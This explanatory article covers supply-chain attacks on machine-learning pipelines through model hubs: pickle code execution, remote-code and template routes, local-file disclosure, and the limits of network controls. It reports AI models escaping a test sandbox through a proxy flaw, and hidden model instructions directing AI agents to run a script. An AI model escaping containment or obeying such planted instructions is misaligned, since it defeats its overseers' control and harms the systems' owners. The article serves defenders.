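# Limits of Network Controls and Input Filtering Against AI Supply-Chain Attacks

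## What enters a machine-learning pipeline from outside?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target takes in from others, such as a software library, an update or, in machine learning, a model or dataset. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so companies, universities and hobbyists download models that others have trained, adapt them to their own purposes and feed them data that others have collected. A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of programs that fetches this material, prepares it, uses it to train or adapt a model, and runs the resulting model. An artefact is any file or repository that a pipeline takes in, such as model weights, a dataset, a configuration, a tokenizer or accompanying code.

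Organisations defend their computers with network controls (firewalls, proxies and address filters that allow or block connections) and with filters that check incoming material for signs of danger. How well either works against a hostile artefact depends on at what point the artefact does its harm. Finding that point requires tracing the artefact from its publisher to the machine that opens it.

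### The hub and its repositories

People usually share models and datasets through a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download them. The largest belongs to Hugging Face. Its documentation lists over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are small hosted applications. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), a study of attacks that evade model scanners, reports over 2.5 million models, 13 million users and 18.9 million visitors a month. The model counts probably differ only because they were taken at different times, as the hub grows fast. According to AI World, a website that tracks the hub, the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took only 335. Staff could not review uploads at that rate, so software checks them.

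The hub stores each model or dataset in a repository, a folder tracked by Git, the system programmers use to record versions of their source code. Each saved change is called a commit and has its own identifier. By default, users get the line of commits named "main".

People speak of downloading "a model" as if it were one file. The weights, the numbers that training produced, do take up nearly all the space, but a typical repository for a language model holds a good deal besides:

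- A configuration, which records such things as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The loading software uses it to choose the right kind of model.
- Tokenizer files, with the vocabulary and the rules for turning text into numbers and back.
- A chat template, which lays out a conversation in the form that the model expects. As Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains, this is a template in Jinja, a language with Python-like syntax, including loops and conditions.
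- Python files, where the model has an architecture that the standard library does not include.
- A README, with a description for human readers and sometimes a block of settings for the hub's own software.
- By-products of training. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, mention one very common example, a file of training settings that Hugging Face's Transformers library saves automatically in pickle, Python's general storage format.

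Several of these are closer to programs than to data. A template has to run to produce text, and the Python files are ordinary source code. A dataset repository looks simpler, with tables or text files and a README, but some have also included a Python script for loading the data.

### A model, from upload to use

Suppose a researcher has adapted a language model to legal texts and an engineer at a company wants to try it. The researcher publishes the model with a single command, which uploads the files to a repository under the researcher's account, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Nobody at Hugging Face has to approve the upload first.

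The commit sets off the hub's checks. According to Hugging Face, the antivirus program ClamAV scans for known malware, picklescan scans for dangerous code in pickle files, and a third tool scans for passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake. Pradhan and colleagues also list the commercial scanners JFrog and Guardian, and the malware service VirusTotal. The results appear as badges beside the files. A scan can take up to a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and a file without a badge may be queued, still being scanned, or affected by a scanning error. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, visitors see a warning, and the documentation advises the owner to remove it.

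The checks are advisory, and the user decides whether to act on them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 21 pickle-based model files that the hub labelled "unsafe". The most popular of these had about 600,000 downloads a month. The label did not keep users away, although Qin and colleagues class these particular files as harmless.

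The engineer now asks for the model in one line of code. A library fetches the files over an ordinary web connection, taking the newest version unless the engineer specifies one, and puts them in a cache, a folder on the local disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the library stores the contents of each file once, under a name derived from those contents, and records in a small text file which commit "main" referred to at the latest download. Other programs on the same machine can use the stored copy, so a hostile file would remain available to them without a second download. At this point, the machine has only copied the files and has not acted on their contents.

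At the next step, software called a loader opens the artefact and turns its bytes into objects in memory. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that, for a model of this kind, the loader uses the configuration to select a model class, builds a model of that shape with random weights, then reads the stored weights and puts them in place. Reading them involves deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from the bytes of a stored file. The loader first looks for weights in safetensors, a format that stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. If the repository has no such file, the loader may fall back on pickle, an older format whose files contain instructions that can import and call functions when loaded. Pickle is still in use, and Qin and colleagues found it in 929 of the 10,023 repositories they examined (9.3%).

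If the model needs its own Python files, the loader runs those too, but only if the engineer turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it on only for repositories whose code the user has read. The code may change after the user reads it, so Hugging Face also recommends specifying the exact commit to load.

Once the model is in memory, it answers questions, or the engineer trains it further on the company's own documents. The engineer may then publish the further-trained model, which becomes an artefact in somebody else's pipeline.

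### A dataset, from upload to training

The first machine to open a dataset's files may belong to the hub itself. Hugging Face processes datasets in advance so that each dataset's page can show a table that visitors can browse, search and filter. According to Hugging Face's *DEVELOPER GUIDE* for the separate service involved, the hub notifies the service whenever somebody creates or updates a dataset, and the service adds a job to a queue.

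Programs called workers take the jobs from the queue. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* lists three kinds of job. One identifies the dataset's subsets and splits (portions set aside for purposes such as training or testing), another extracts the first 100 rows, and the third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet, a format for large tables, and publishes the converted files. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the conversion covers the first 5 gigabytes of any dataset not already in Parquet. Hugging Face stores the results so that visitors do not have to wait for them to be computed.

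Two features of this arrangement matter for security. Processing starts without any visitor requesting it, and a stranger can upload both the data and some of the instructions for processing it. The settings at the top of the README can specify which files the viewer reads and which split they belong to.

After that, the dataset reaches users much as the model did. A user finds it, loads it with a line of code (or streams it piece by piece if it is too large for the disk) and trains a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make its outputs fit the examples better, so whoever wrote the examples influences how the model will behave.

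### Who is exposed, and to what

Two parties open files from strangers, and the first is the user who loads a model or dataset from the hub. Users can choose among publishers, wait for the scan, read the code or decide not to load the file. But they do not always make this choice knowingly. Ohayon and colleagues point out that some software packages fetch a model from a remote repository without telling the user, and that a harmless-looking repository can depend on a malicious one. A familiar publisher's name is no guarantee of safety either, because attackers can use a trusted vendor's leaked access keys to upload files in its name.

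A platform that processes uploads automatically has given up most of its freedom to choose what it opens, because its service is to open files from strangers. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A company that collects public datasets every night and converts them without human review is in the same position, even if it thinks of itself as a user.

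An attacker may want one of three things from either party. The most powerful is the ability to run code. Code that runs inside a loader has the same permissions as the program that called the loader, so it can read, change or delete whatever that program can, and it can start other programs.

A less serious attack only reads local files. The attacker gets the loader to open a file already on the machine and return its contents as if they belonged to the dataset, but runs no code of their own. Such files can contain passwords and access keys, which may help the attacker carry out further attacks. In the July 2026 case, according to the security company Elastic, the dataset first exposed files and then led to code execution.

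The remaining aim is to change what a model learns. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a question. A user can also acquire a backdoor by downloading a model that someone has already trained this way. These attacks work even when the data loader and training program run correctly, because the harm comes from the content of the training examples.

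Initial compromise is the moment when an attacker first runs code or reads protected data inside a system. For the user of a model, this typically happens when the model loads, after the download and before it produces any answers. For the platform, it happens while the worker reads or converts the upload. Earlier steps only deliver the file. Later steps, such as stealing credentials, moving to other machines and sending data out, depend on the foothold gained in the initial compromise. Poisoning does not fit this definition because the system's owner does the training for the attacker, who therefore needs no foothold.

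### Firewalls, lists, hashes and signatures

Four basic security tools come up at different points along this path, and each answers a narrower question than its name may suggest.

A firewall controls which connections may pass between a machine or network and the rest of the world. In its simplest form, it checks the address at each end, the port number (which indicates the type of service) and the direction of the connection against a set of rules. A proxy, which makes connections on behalf of other machines, can apply similar rules to the names of websites. An administrator might use such a rule to let a training server connect only to the hub, but the rule does not check whether a particular file from the hub is safe to open. Some products also inspect the contents of traffic, and these have the same weaknesses as other scanners.

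An allowlist specifies what is permitted and blocks everything else, while a denylist specifies what is blocked and permits everything else. The entries can be network addresses, programs or file types. In tools that deal with pickle files, as Qin and colleagues describe, they are the functions and classes that a file may or may not use. An allowlist tends to block harmless things that its author did not foresee, whereas a denylist tends to let through unforeseen harmful ones. An allowlist can also let through harmful things if its author permits something that is more dangerous than it looks.

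A hash is a short string that a function computes from a file's contents. The function SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a sound function, nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. Hugging Face's cache relies on this. If a new version of a repository changes only the README, the weights keep their hash and the cache stores them once. Someone who has recorded a file's hash can also confirm later that they have exactly the same file. This doesn't show that the file is safe, because a file that was malicious when its hash was recorded will still match.

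A digital signature links a file to the person or organisation that signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signature came from a different key. Uploaders on Hugging Face can sign their commits, but according to the company's guide *Pickle Scanning*, a signed commit guarantees a file's origin and not its safety. That guarantee is useful if the engineer knows the researcher and has good reason to trust them, but if the researcher is a stranger, a valid signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the stranger's key.

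## How can opening a model or dataset run an attacker's code?

An attacker can craft a model or dataset file that makes the loader do more than the user expects. Files in some formats contain instructions, which the loader runs by design. Files in other formats contain only data, but the loader may use that data to choose a program to run or another file to open, or may mishandle it because of a bug. These attacks differ in what the victim has to do and what the attacker gains.

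Pickle is the most common route. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use it.

### The pickle machine

Pickle stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Python includes a small interpreter, the pickle machine, that carries them out. Comments in Python's source code, available in a copy kept by the Android Open Source Project, describe how the machine works. It keeps objects on a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and in a memo, a numbered store for objects it will need again. It carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches the instruction STOP. It then returns the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

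Loading a pickle file that contains only plain data just rebuilds that data. Hugging Face gives the example of a file containing one line of text, which takes five instructions. Two give the format version and the length of the data, one puts the text on the stack, one copies it to the memo, and the last is STOP.

The machine that runs a pickle file's instructions has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but it can import Python functions and call them. One of these functions, exec, runs text as a Python program, so a pickle file that calls exec can do anything Python can do.

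Qin and colleagues divide the security-sensitive operations into three kinds: import, invoke and alter.

An import operation fetches a function or class and puts it on the stack. The usual instruction, GLOBAL, names a module (a unit of Python code, often a single file) and something inside it. Pradhan and colleagues explain that the pickle machine finds what it needs through Python's table of already imported modules. If the module is not there yet, Python imports it, which runs the statements in it. An import can therefore do harm before the file calls any function, if the attacker has managed to place their own module where Python will find it.

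According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, a pickle file stores the names of functions and classes but not their code. An attacker can therefore use only functions that already exist on the victim's machine. This restriction is weak, because every Python installation includes `exec` and functions that pass commands to the operating system.

The invoke operation REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Other instructions create objects from classes. BUILD, which restores an object's saved state, can also run code if the object's class defines a method for that purpose.

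An alter operation changes an existing object, for instance by adding an item to a list or an entry to a dictionary. The object is normally part of the model that the machine is rebuilding, but the same instructions also work on imported objects that the rest of the program uses. In one attack that Qin and colleagues describe, the file changes a registry that Python uses to look up functions by number, so a later import instruction fetches a different function from the one the number previously stood for.

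### A harmless stream, step by step

The stream below imports print, Python's function for displaying text, and calls it with the word "hello". Its six instructions match, in type and order, those that LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, lists for an example from Python's documentation. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
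| GLOBAL, with the names "builtins" and "print" | Fetches the function print from the module builtins | print |
| MARK | Adds a marker to show where the arguments begin | print, marker |
| STRING, with the text "hello" | Adds the text | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Replaces the marker and everything above it with a tuple, a fixed group of values | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the function and the tuple, calls print with "hello", and adds the value that print returns | None |
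| STOP | Takes off the top object and returns it to the program | (empty) |

The fifth instruction prints the word on the screen. The program that opened the file receives print's return value, None, which is Python's value for "nothing".

A user who expected a model would notice this, but a file can contain both a call and a working model. In a Hugging Face example, a harmless print call is added to a pickled message. When the file is loaded, Python prints the extra text and then returns the original message. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes a similar change to a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The added call lists the files in the current folder and comes before the instructions that rebuild the network.

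The machine also does not check the whole file before it starts. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher named Zanki compares it to an interpreter that carries out instructions as it reads them, even if the file is corrupt further on. An error message at the end of loading therefore doesn't mean that the attack failed. Checking after loading that the result is a model doesn't help either, because any harmful call has already run.

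Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several PyTorch files on Hugging Face that attackers used to run system commands when a user opened them with torch.load, PyTorch's loading function. The commands downloaded and started a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model.

The victim only has to open the file with a loader that lets pickle import whatever the file names. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of functions and classes, so an attacker targeting PyTorch needs a victim with an older version, a user or library that has turned the restriction off, or a way around it.

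### Why legitimate models call functions

Some objects can't be rebuilt just by copying their contents. Python's documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. The object holds an open connection to the file, which wouldn't work later or on another machine, so its class leaves the connection out of the pickle and saves the file's name and current line number instead. Loading the pickle then has to run a method of the class that reopens the file and skips ahead to the saved line.

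Machine-learning libraries have similar needs. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor, an array of numbers such as a model's weights. When Python saves the tensor, its class's `__reduce__` method supplies the name of a function that reads weights from a file, along with the file's name. When Python loads the tensor, the pickle machine calls that function and puts the result on the stack. Library authors can use this mechanism to rebuild almost any object without designing their own file format.

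Even very simple files import and call Python code. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2024) lists the instructions of a small vocabulary file, which uses GLOBAL to import OrderedDict, a standard Python dictionary class, and REDUCE to call it with no arguments. The same two instructions import and call print in the stream above, so their presence in a file is not a sign of an attack. Whether a call is dangerous depends on the function, its arguments and sometimes on what earlier instructions have changed.

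Up to Python 2.2, pickle's REDUCE instruction refused to call an ordinary function unless somebody had registered or marked it as safe. Python 2.3 removed this check. According to comments in the source code, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that opening untrusted pickles was safe, and no use of pickle justified the work. Removing the check was reasonable when programs mostly used pickle to store their own data. People now use it to exchange models with strangers, although Python's documentation tells them to open only data they trust. Kellas and colleagues found that Hugging Face repositories containing pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month.

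Users may not realise that they are opening a pickle file. Casey and colleagues note that PyTorch's own format is built on pickle, as are Dill and Joblib, two other tools for saving Python objects. The file extension is not a reliable guide either. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had extensions suggesting pickle but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and found that 685 needed pickle and 580 did not. They could not access the remaining file.

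### Python files, configurations and stored functions

An attacker can also run code without pickle by putting it in the Python files that define a model's custom architecture. The model's configuration specifies which file and class to use. If the user has turned on trust_remote_code, the Transformers library downloads the file, imports it and creates the model from the class. The import runs every statement at the top level of the file, and creating the model runs more of its code. The setting does not sandbox this code or otherwise limit what it can do.

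Someone has to turn on the setting for this route to work, but the user may not do so deliberately. Sample code on a model's page may include the setting, and a user who copies the sample turns it on without thinking. A program built on the library can also turn it on for its users. On a platform that processes uploads automatically, the operator has decided in advance for every file. In its first account of the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face named a dataset loader that ran remote code as one of the two ways in.

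Python source is easier to read than a pickle file, so a careful user can review it, but the review also has to cover whatever the file imports. A short, harmless-looking file can import a package from PyPI, Python's public package index, and Pradhan and colleagues note that community-run indexes lack automated security vetting. The trust_remote_code setting covers only Python files of this kind. When it is off, a pickle file in the same repository can still call functions unless the loader restricts pickle separately.

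A configuration file can also cause code to run, though less visibly. Pradhan and colleagues describe an attack on users who load a whole project through a library. The library reads the project's configuration and opens the files listed there, one of which is a malicious pickle. The user asked for a model by name and never chose to open that file. Some libraries also accept the name of a Python class or function in a configuration, along with arguments, and call it. This is much the same import and call as in pickle, written in readable text. If the library only accepts names from a fixed list of known model types, the attacker can choose a type but cannot add code, whereas a library that imports any name it finds gives the attacker much the same power as pickle does.

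Models built with Keras, another machine-learning library, can include a Lambda layer, which applies a function of the developer's choice. Keras has allowed that function to be stored in the model itself. Casey and colleagues explain that an attacker can put harmful code in such a layer, and that the code runs when the model is loaded. In Keras versions above 2.13, the program that loads the model has to contain the function's definition, so the attacker must also persuade the victim to use a loading script that the attacker wrote.

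Casey and colleagues also class ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as unsafe, but on weaker grounds. They hid a command in the metadata of an ONNX model, where developers usually record how they produced it. Loading the model does not run the command. The victim has to extract the command and execute it, or run a script from the attacker that does so. The same is true of their attack on TorchScript, a PyTorch format with room for extra files. Running an attacker's script compromises the victim whatever format the model uses. Kellas and colleagues agree that someone could abuse certain ONNX operations in specific settings, but they know of no real attacks.

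### Templates that run as programs

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. In Jinja, the language of chat templates, a gap can contain an expression, which Jinja evaluates and replaces with the result. For example, "2 * 3" becomes 6 in the finished text.

Every value in a Jinja template is a Python object with links to its class and, through the class, to other parts of the running program. If nothing blocks these links, an expression in the template can follow them from a harmless piece of text to a function that runs commands. A sandbox here is a version of the template engine that blocks access to the dangerous links and functions.

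The same file can therefore be harmless in one program and dangerous in another, depending on how the program fills in the template. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Transformers fills in chat templates inside a sandbox to limit such attacks. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, did not sandbox the chat templates in GGUF files. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5760 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The sandbox must also be sound, and trackr.live mentions a flaw in Jinja itself, CVE-2025-27516.

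A GGUF file can be safe to parse and still carry a program, in the form of a template. Qin and colleagues class GGUF as a data-based format, which holds only predefined kinds of content and no instructions for rebuilding objects. A parser can read the whole file and treat the template as text. The risk arises later, when another part of the software evaluates that text to prepare the model's input, and by then the user may believe that the file has loaded safely.

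The victim has to load the model and use it in a program that evaluates the template without an effective sandbox. There is no setting like trust_remote_code to turn on, because people expect a chat model to format their messages. A dataset can also run code this way if the software that processes it evaluates templates in its configuration. Hugging Face says the intruder used this method to run code on its machines in July 2026.

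### References to other files on the machine

Some data formats let a file refer to data stored elsewhere. HDF5, a format for large collections of numerical data, has a feature called external raw storage. The HDF5 file describes an array, including its shape and number type, and names a separate file that holds the values. A laboratory might use this to describe existing measurement files without copying terabytes of data. A program reads the array in the usual way and need not know where the values are stored.

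An attacker can use the feature to read files on someone else's computer:

1. The attacker publishes an HDF5 file that gives, as the location of its values, the path of a file likely to exist on the machine that will process the dataset.
2. The loader on that machine follows the path and reads the file's bytes as if they were numbers or text in the dataset.
3. The service displays or publishes the result, as a dataset viewer normally does.
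4. The attacker downloads the result and turns the values back into the original bytes.

ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes this step of the July 2026 intrusion as "pure file disclosure". According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attacker obtained the worker's source code and its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included secrets and access tokens.

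A dataset's configuration can have the same effect without any unusual feature in the data format. If the configuration specifies where the dataset's files are, and the loader accepts local paths as well as web addresses, an attacker can enter a local path. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the July attack this way.

This attack works only if the loader follows local references and the contents can get back to the attacker. A platform that publishes what it has read meets both conditions. A user who opens the same file on a laptop is in much less danger, because the loader only shows them their own data. The attacker sees that data only if the user publishes the converted dataset or sends it to a service the attacker can read.

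### Memory errors in the parser

The earlier routes use features that work as intended, but the last depends on a bug in the parser, the part of the loader that interprets a file's structure. Developers often write parsers in C or C++ for speed, but these languages do not automatically check whether a program stays inside the memory it has reserved.

Suppose a file begins with the number of values in an array, followed by the values. The parser multiplies the count by the size of one value and reserves that much memory. If the count is enormous, the result may be too large for the variable that stores it, so it wraps around to a small number. The parser then reserves a small block and copies a large amount of data into it, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A similar mistake when reading from an array can make the program return data from outside it.

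Most such errors crash the program, but an attacker who controls the excess bytes may be able to overwrite something that determines which code runs next. This takes detailed knowledge of the particular program and version, and modern operating systems make it harder by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. The victim only has to open the file in a program with the flaw. Any format could be exposed to this kind of attack, since even a list of plain numbers needs a parser. But the flaw is in one parser rather than in the format, so a corrected version of the parser removes it. Correcting the pickle machine in this way would mean removing a feature that legitimate models use.

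Marshal, a simpler storage module that Python uses mainly for its own compiled files, shows the difference. Its documentation has carried a warning against untrusted data much like pickle's. *Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* (2014) describes a failed attempt to run code by loading marshal data and reports no known way to do it. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, still called the warning legitimate, citing the module's C code.

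### The routes side by side

| Route | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | A user or service opens it with a loader that lets it import and call functions freely | Runs code |
| Python files in the repository | The user, or software acting for the user, turns on trust_remote_code | Runs code |
| Configuration that names code or a pickle file | The user loads the project with a library that follows the configuration without restriction | Runs code |
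| Function in a Keras Lambda layer | The user loads the model in an older version, or with the attacker's script in a newer one | Runs code |
| Command in ONNX or TorchScript metadata | The user extracts and executes it, or runs a script that does | Runs code |
| Template | A program evaluates it without an effective sandbox | Runs code |
| Reference to a local file | The loader follows it, and the contents get back to the attacker | Reads files |
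| Memory error | The user or service opens the file with a flawed version of the parser | Usually a crash; sometimes exposes memory or runs code |

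## What do network controls miss, and what can they still stop?

Every route in the table above starts with a program on the victim's machine, after the file has crossed the network. To prevent the harm, a firewall or filter therefore has to recognise the file or its source on the way in. How much it can recognise depends on which part of the download it can inspect.

### What each control decides on

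When the engineer's machine fetches a model from the hub, it first asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, for the hub's numerical address. A DNS filter can refuse to answer based only on the name. The machine then opens a connection to that address. A firewall can block the connection based on the address and port, and an address allowlist can block it based on the address alone. Neither can identify which repository the engineer is requesting, because encryption hides what the two machines exchange after they connect.

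An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can allow or block a transfer based on the full web address, whether the machine is fetching or uploading, and the contents of the file. It keeps one encrypted connection with the engineer's machine and a second with the hub. The organisation has to install the proxy's own certificate on each machine, because programs otherwise reject the connection as a possible impersonation of the hub.

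In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported on a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), lists one IP address, three domain names and eight URLs that defenders should block. A firewall can block the IP address, and a DNS filter can block the domain names. But seven of the URLs point to repositories on Hugging Face and the eighth to a document on a public text-sharing service, so only an inspecting proxy can block them without also blocking the rest of both sites.

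Attackers also set up their connections to give some of these controls little information to act on. Rapid7 found a malicious PyTorch file whose control server sat behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays traffic through Cloudflare's own network. The address visible to a firewall belongs to Cloudflare, and blocking it may also block unrelated websites. In March 2026, an attacker used a fake copy of the language model Qwen2 that connected directly to a numerical address at Amazon's data centre in Singapore. A DNS filter would have missed this because there was no name to look up. halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* notes that the connection used port 11014 and that attackers pick such unusual ports to get past basic firewall rules. This works if the firewall blocks only a few known ports, but a firewall that permits outgoing connections only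 on the ordinary web ports would have stopped this one.

### The pipeline asks for the file

Firewalls are good at blocking connections that strangers open from outside. In a supply-chain attack through a model hub, the pipeline itself opens the connection to download a file, so the hostname, address, port and direction are the same as for a harmless download. The administrator has deliberately allowed this connection because the pipeline needs it to work.

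An administrator with an inspecting proxy could go further and permit only certain repositories. This reduces the risk, but somebody has to decide which repositories to permit, and the proxy only enforces that decision. The rule also doesn't control what the publisher later uploads to a permitted repository.

Network controls miss harm that involves no network connection. For example, an address allowlist could not have stopped the malicious dataset of July 2026 from reading local files, because a local file path has no network destination to check.

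### One file, two loaders

Even when a proxy scans a whole file, the scan doesn't show what software will open it, and whether the file does harm can depend on that software. Suppose two servers behind the same proxy download the same malicious pickle file. The first has PyTorch 2.6 with its default settings, and its loader rejects the file. The second has an older version, whose loader runs the malicious code in it.

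A campaign that the software company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 shows this in a single repository. The attacker put the same credential-stealing code in Python files and two pickle files, and added a chat template that tried to break out of Jinja's sandbox. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), current PyTorch blocks the pickle files by default and the Transformers library blocks the template, but servers that fill in templates with plain Jinja don't block it. The Python files run only with trust_remote_code turned on. The repository would therefore not have harmed a user with current software and default settings, but it could have stolen credentials from someone with an older version of PyTorch or with trust_remote_code turned on.

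The proxy should block a plainly malicious file for everyone, since a server with a strict loader could not have used it anyway. The choice is harder when some loaders can use the file safely. For example, a GGUF file may have sound weights but a hostile chat template. Blocking it denies a working model to users whose software supplies its own template, but allowing it exposes users whose software evaluates the template without a sandbox.

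Pickle files raise the same problem in another way, because the functions they name come from the packages installed on the machine. A file that calls a library's own rebuilding function is safe where the genuine library is installed but dangerous where someone has substituted a malicious package of the same name, and the file is identical in both cases.

An organisation can work around this by blocking any file that contains code some loader might run, though this will also block some legitimate models. Or it can configure the proxy with the loaders its machines use, and have it assess each file against those loaders. The second approach is more precise, but the verdict then depends on the installed loaders as well as the file's bytes, and it goes out of date whenever somebody installs another version.

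A proxy's rules about which files to block can also go out of date when a researcher finds a new flaw, even if no one installs anything. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at Pluto found a flaw in Transformers that let a single field in a model's configuration run code, even with trust_remote_code turned off. Before the flaw was known, there was no reason for a proxy to block a small text file of settings, and the same file is harmless again once Transformers is updated.

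In another case, the fault lay in the order of the loader's steps. Kemerer (2026), writing for CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advises against using Hugging Face's load_custom_generate function on untrusted repositories. Kemerer says programs should check whether the user trusts remote code before they fetch anything or write it to disk, and also recommends clearing unexpected content from the local cache. No fix was available when CERT/CC published the advisory on 1 September 2026. On the network, the function's request looks like any other download from the hub.

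### Private mirrors

Many organisations make their servers use a private mirror instead of contacting the hub directly. The mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of outside packages and models. Somebody approves each package or model once, and every machine then receives the same copy.

A copy of a hostile pickle file behaves exactly as the original does, so a mirror's protection depends on how files are approved for it. One simple approval rule is to wait before admitting new uploads. The fake Qwen2 model went up on 27 March 2026, and a researcher reported it on 30 March. Hugging Face disabled the repositories in the November campaign on the day they appeared. A mirror that held back every new upload for a week would have kept out the fake model and the November repositories without anyone examining a file.

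Waiting doesn't always work. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same malicious script, all uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks before it published its report. An attacker can also change a model that has been available for some time. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes two GGUF models with a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine, attached after the weights. The instruction that made the models tell users to run the trojan was added only on 26 November 2026, in an update to the chat template. A mirror with an older copy would have kept serving the trojan without that instruction, which is much safer but still unacceptable.

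A mirror also has flaws of its own, and it sits between the protected machines and the internet. OpenAI relied on one in July 2026, when it tested two of its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only connection to the internet was a package proxy, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the open internet. Techzine identifies the proxy as Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores packages and AI models. It also describes later attacks on Artifactory in which intruders listed users, groups and sets of credentials. The security firm watchTowr advised organisations with vulnerable versions to patch at once and treat their systems as already compromised.

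Mirrors are still useful because they give an organisation one place to record what came in and to remove it later. Their main security benefit comes after an attack has begun, because servers that fetch everything from the mirror no longer need permission to contact the hub.

### Offline networks

An offline network has no internet connection, so people bring files in on a disk or through a controlled transfer point. The loader inside works as it does anywhere else, so a malicious pickle file can still delete the training data or alter another team's model.

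Keeping a machine offline blocks the parts of an attack that need to receive data from outside or send it back. How much that matters depends on the attack's design. In the two models with the attached trojan, the malicious program was already in the file, so an offline machine could still have run it if the user executed the command that the model displayed. The trojan took its orders over Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and goes to, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Offline, it could have collected passwords but could not have sent them. Three other models in the same report carried hidden instructions telling AI agents with command-line access to download and run a script, and that download would have failed offline.

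People sometimes use "offline" for something much weaker, the loading library's local_files_only setting, which stops the library from looking for files on the hub. This helps against one particular mistake. A program may ask for a model at a local path such as "checkpoints/some-model", and if that folder is missing, the library can read the path as a user name and a repository name on the hub. Whoever has registered "checkpoints" as a user name then supplies the model, and the code too if trust_remote_code is on. Checkmarx, a software security company, calls this "Model Confusion" and registered several such user names itself to keep attackers from taking them. But the setting doesn't restrict code that is already running in the loader, which can open any connection the machine permits.

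### Proxies that scan files

A scanning proxy runs a model scanner or an antivirus program on each download before passing it on. If the scanner recognises a file as malicious, the proxy prevents the initial compromise, even for users who would have ignored a warning on the hub's page. Its success depends on the scanner's accuracy, which varies a great deal.

Even a perfect scanner would have two limits because of the proxy's position. First, the proxy examines a file when it is downloaded, and the harmful part may not be there yet. The script in the fake OpenAI repository contained no malware itself. It held the address of a document elsewhere, which the attacker could change at any time without touching the repository. A scanner could reasonably find the script suspicious because it passed downloaded text to a command interpreter, but it could not examine a program that the attacker had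 not yet put in place.

The other limit is that a proxy checks only what passes through it. A file that reached the loading library's cache before the scanner could recognise it will load again without crossing the network. Files also come in on laptops that people have used at home. To apply a new verdict to old files, an organisation also has to scan its caches and mirrors.

### The fake Privacy Filter

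Once an attacker's code is running, the focus of network controls shifts from inbound to outbound traffic. Egress control limits the outbound connections a machine may make. The strict version permits connections only to a short allowlist of destinations.

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied its description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. Users started the attacker's program themselves, so the attack didn't need a flaw in any loading library. The script displayed fake training output, and then a function whose name suggested an integrity check began to fetch the real attack. HiddenLayer traced the connections that followed on Windows machines. The right-hand column below shows the result on a machine that is allowed to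 contact only the hub.

| Connection | Destination | If only the hub is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| User copies the repository | Hugging Face | Succeeds |
| Script fetches a command | Public text-sharing service | Fails, and the script hides the error |
| Command downloads a batch file, a list of Windows commands | Domain that imitates a blockchain service | Never starts |
| Batch file downloads the final program | The same domain | Never starts |
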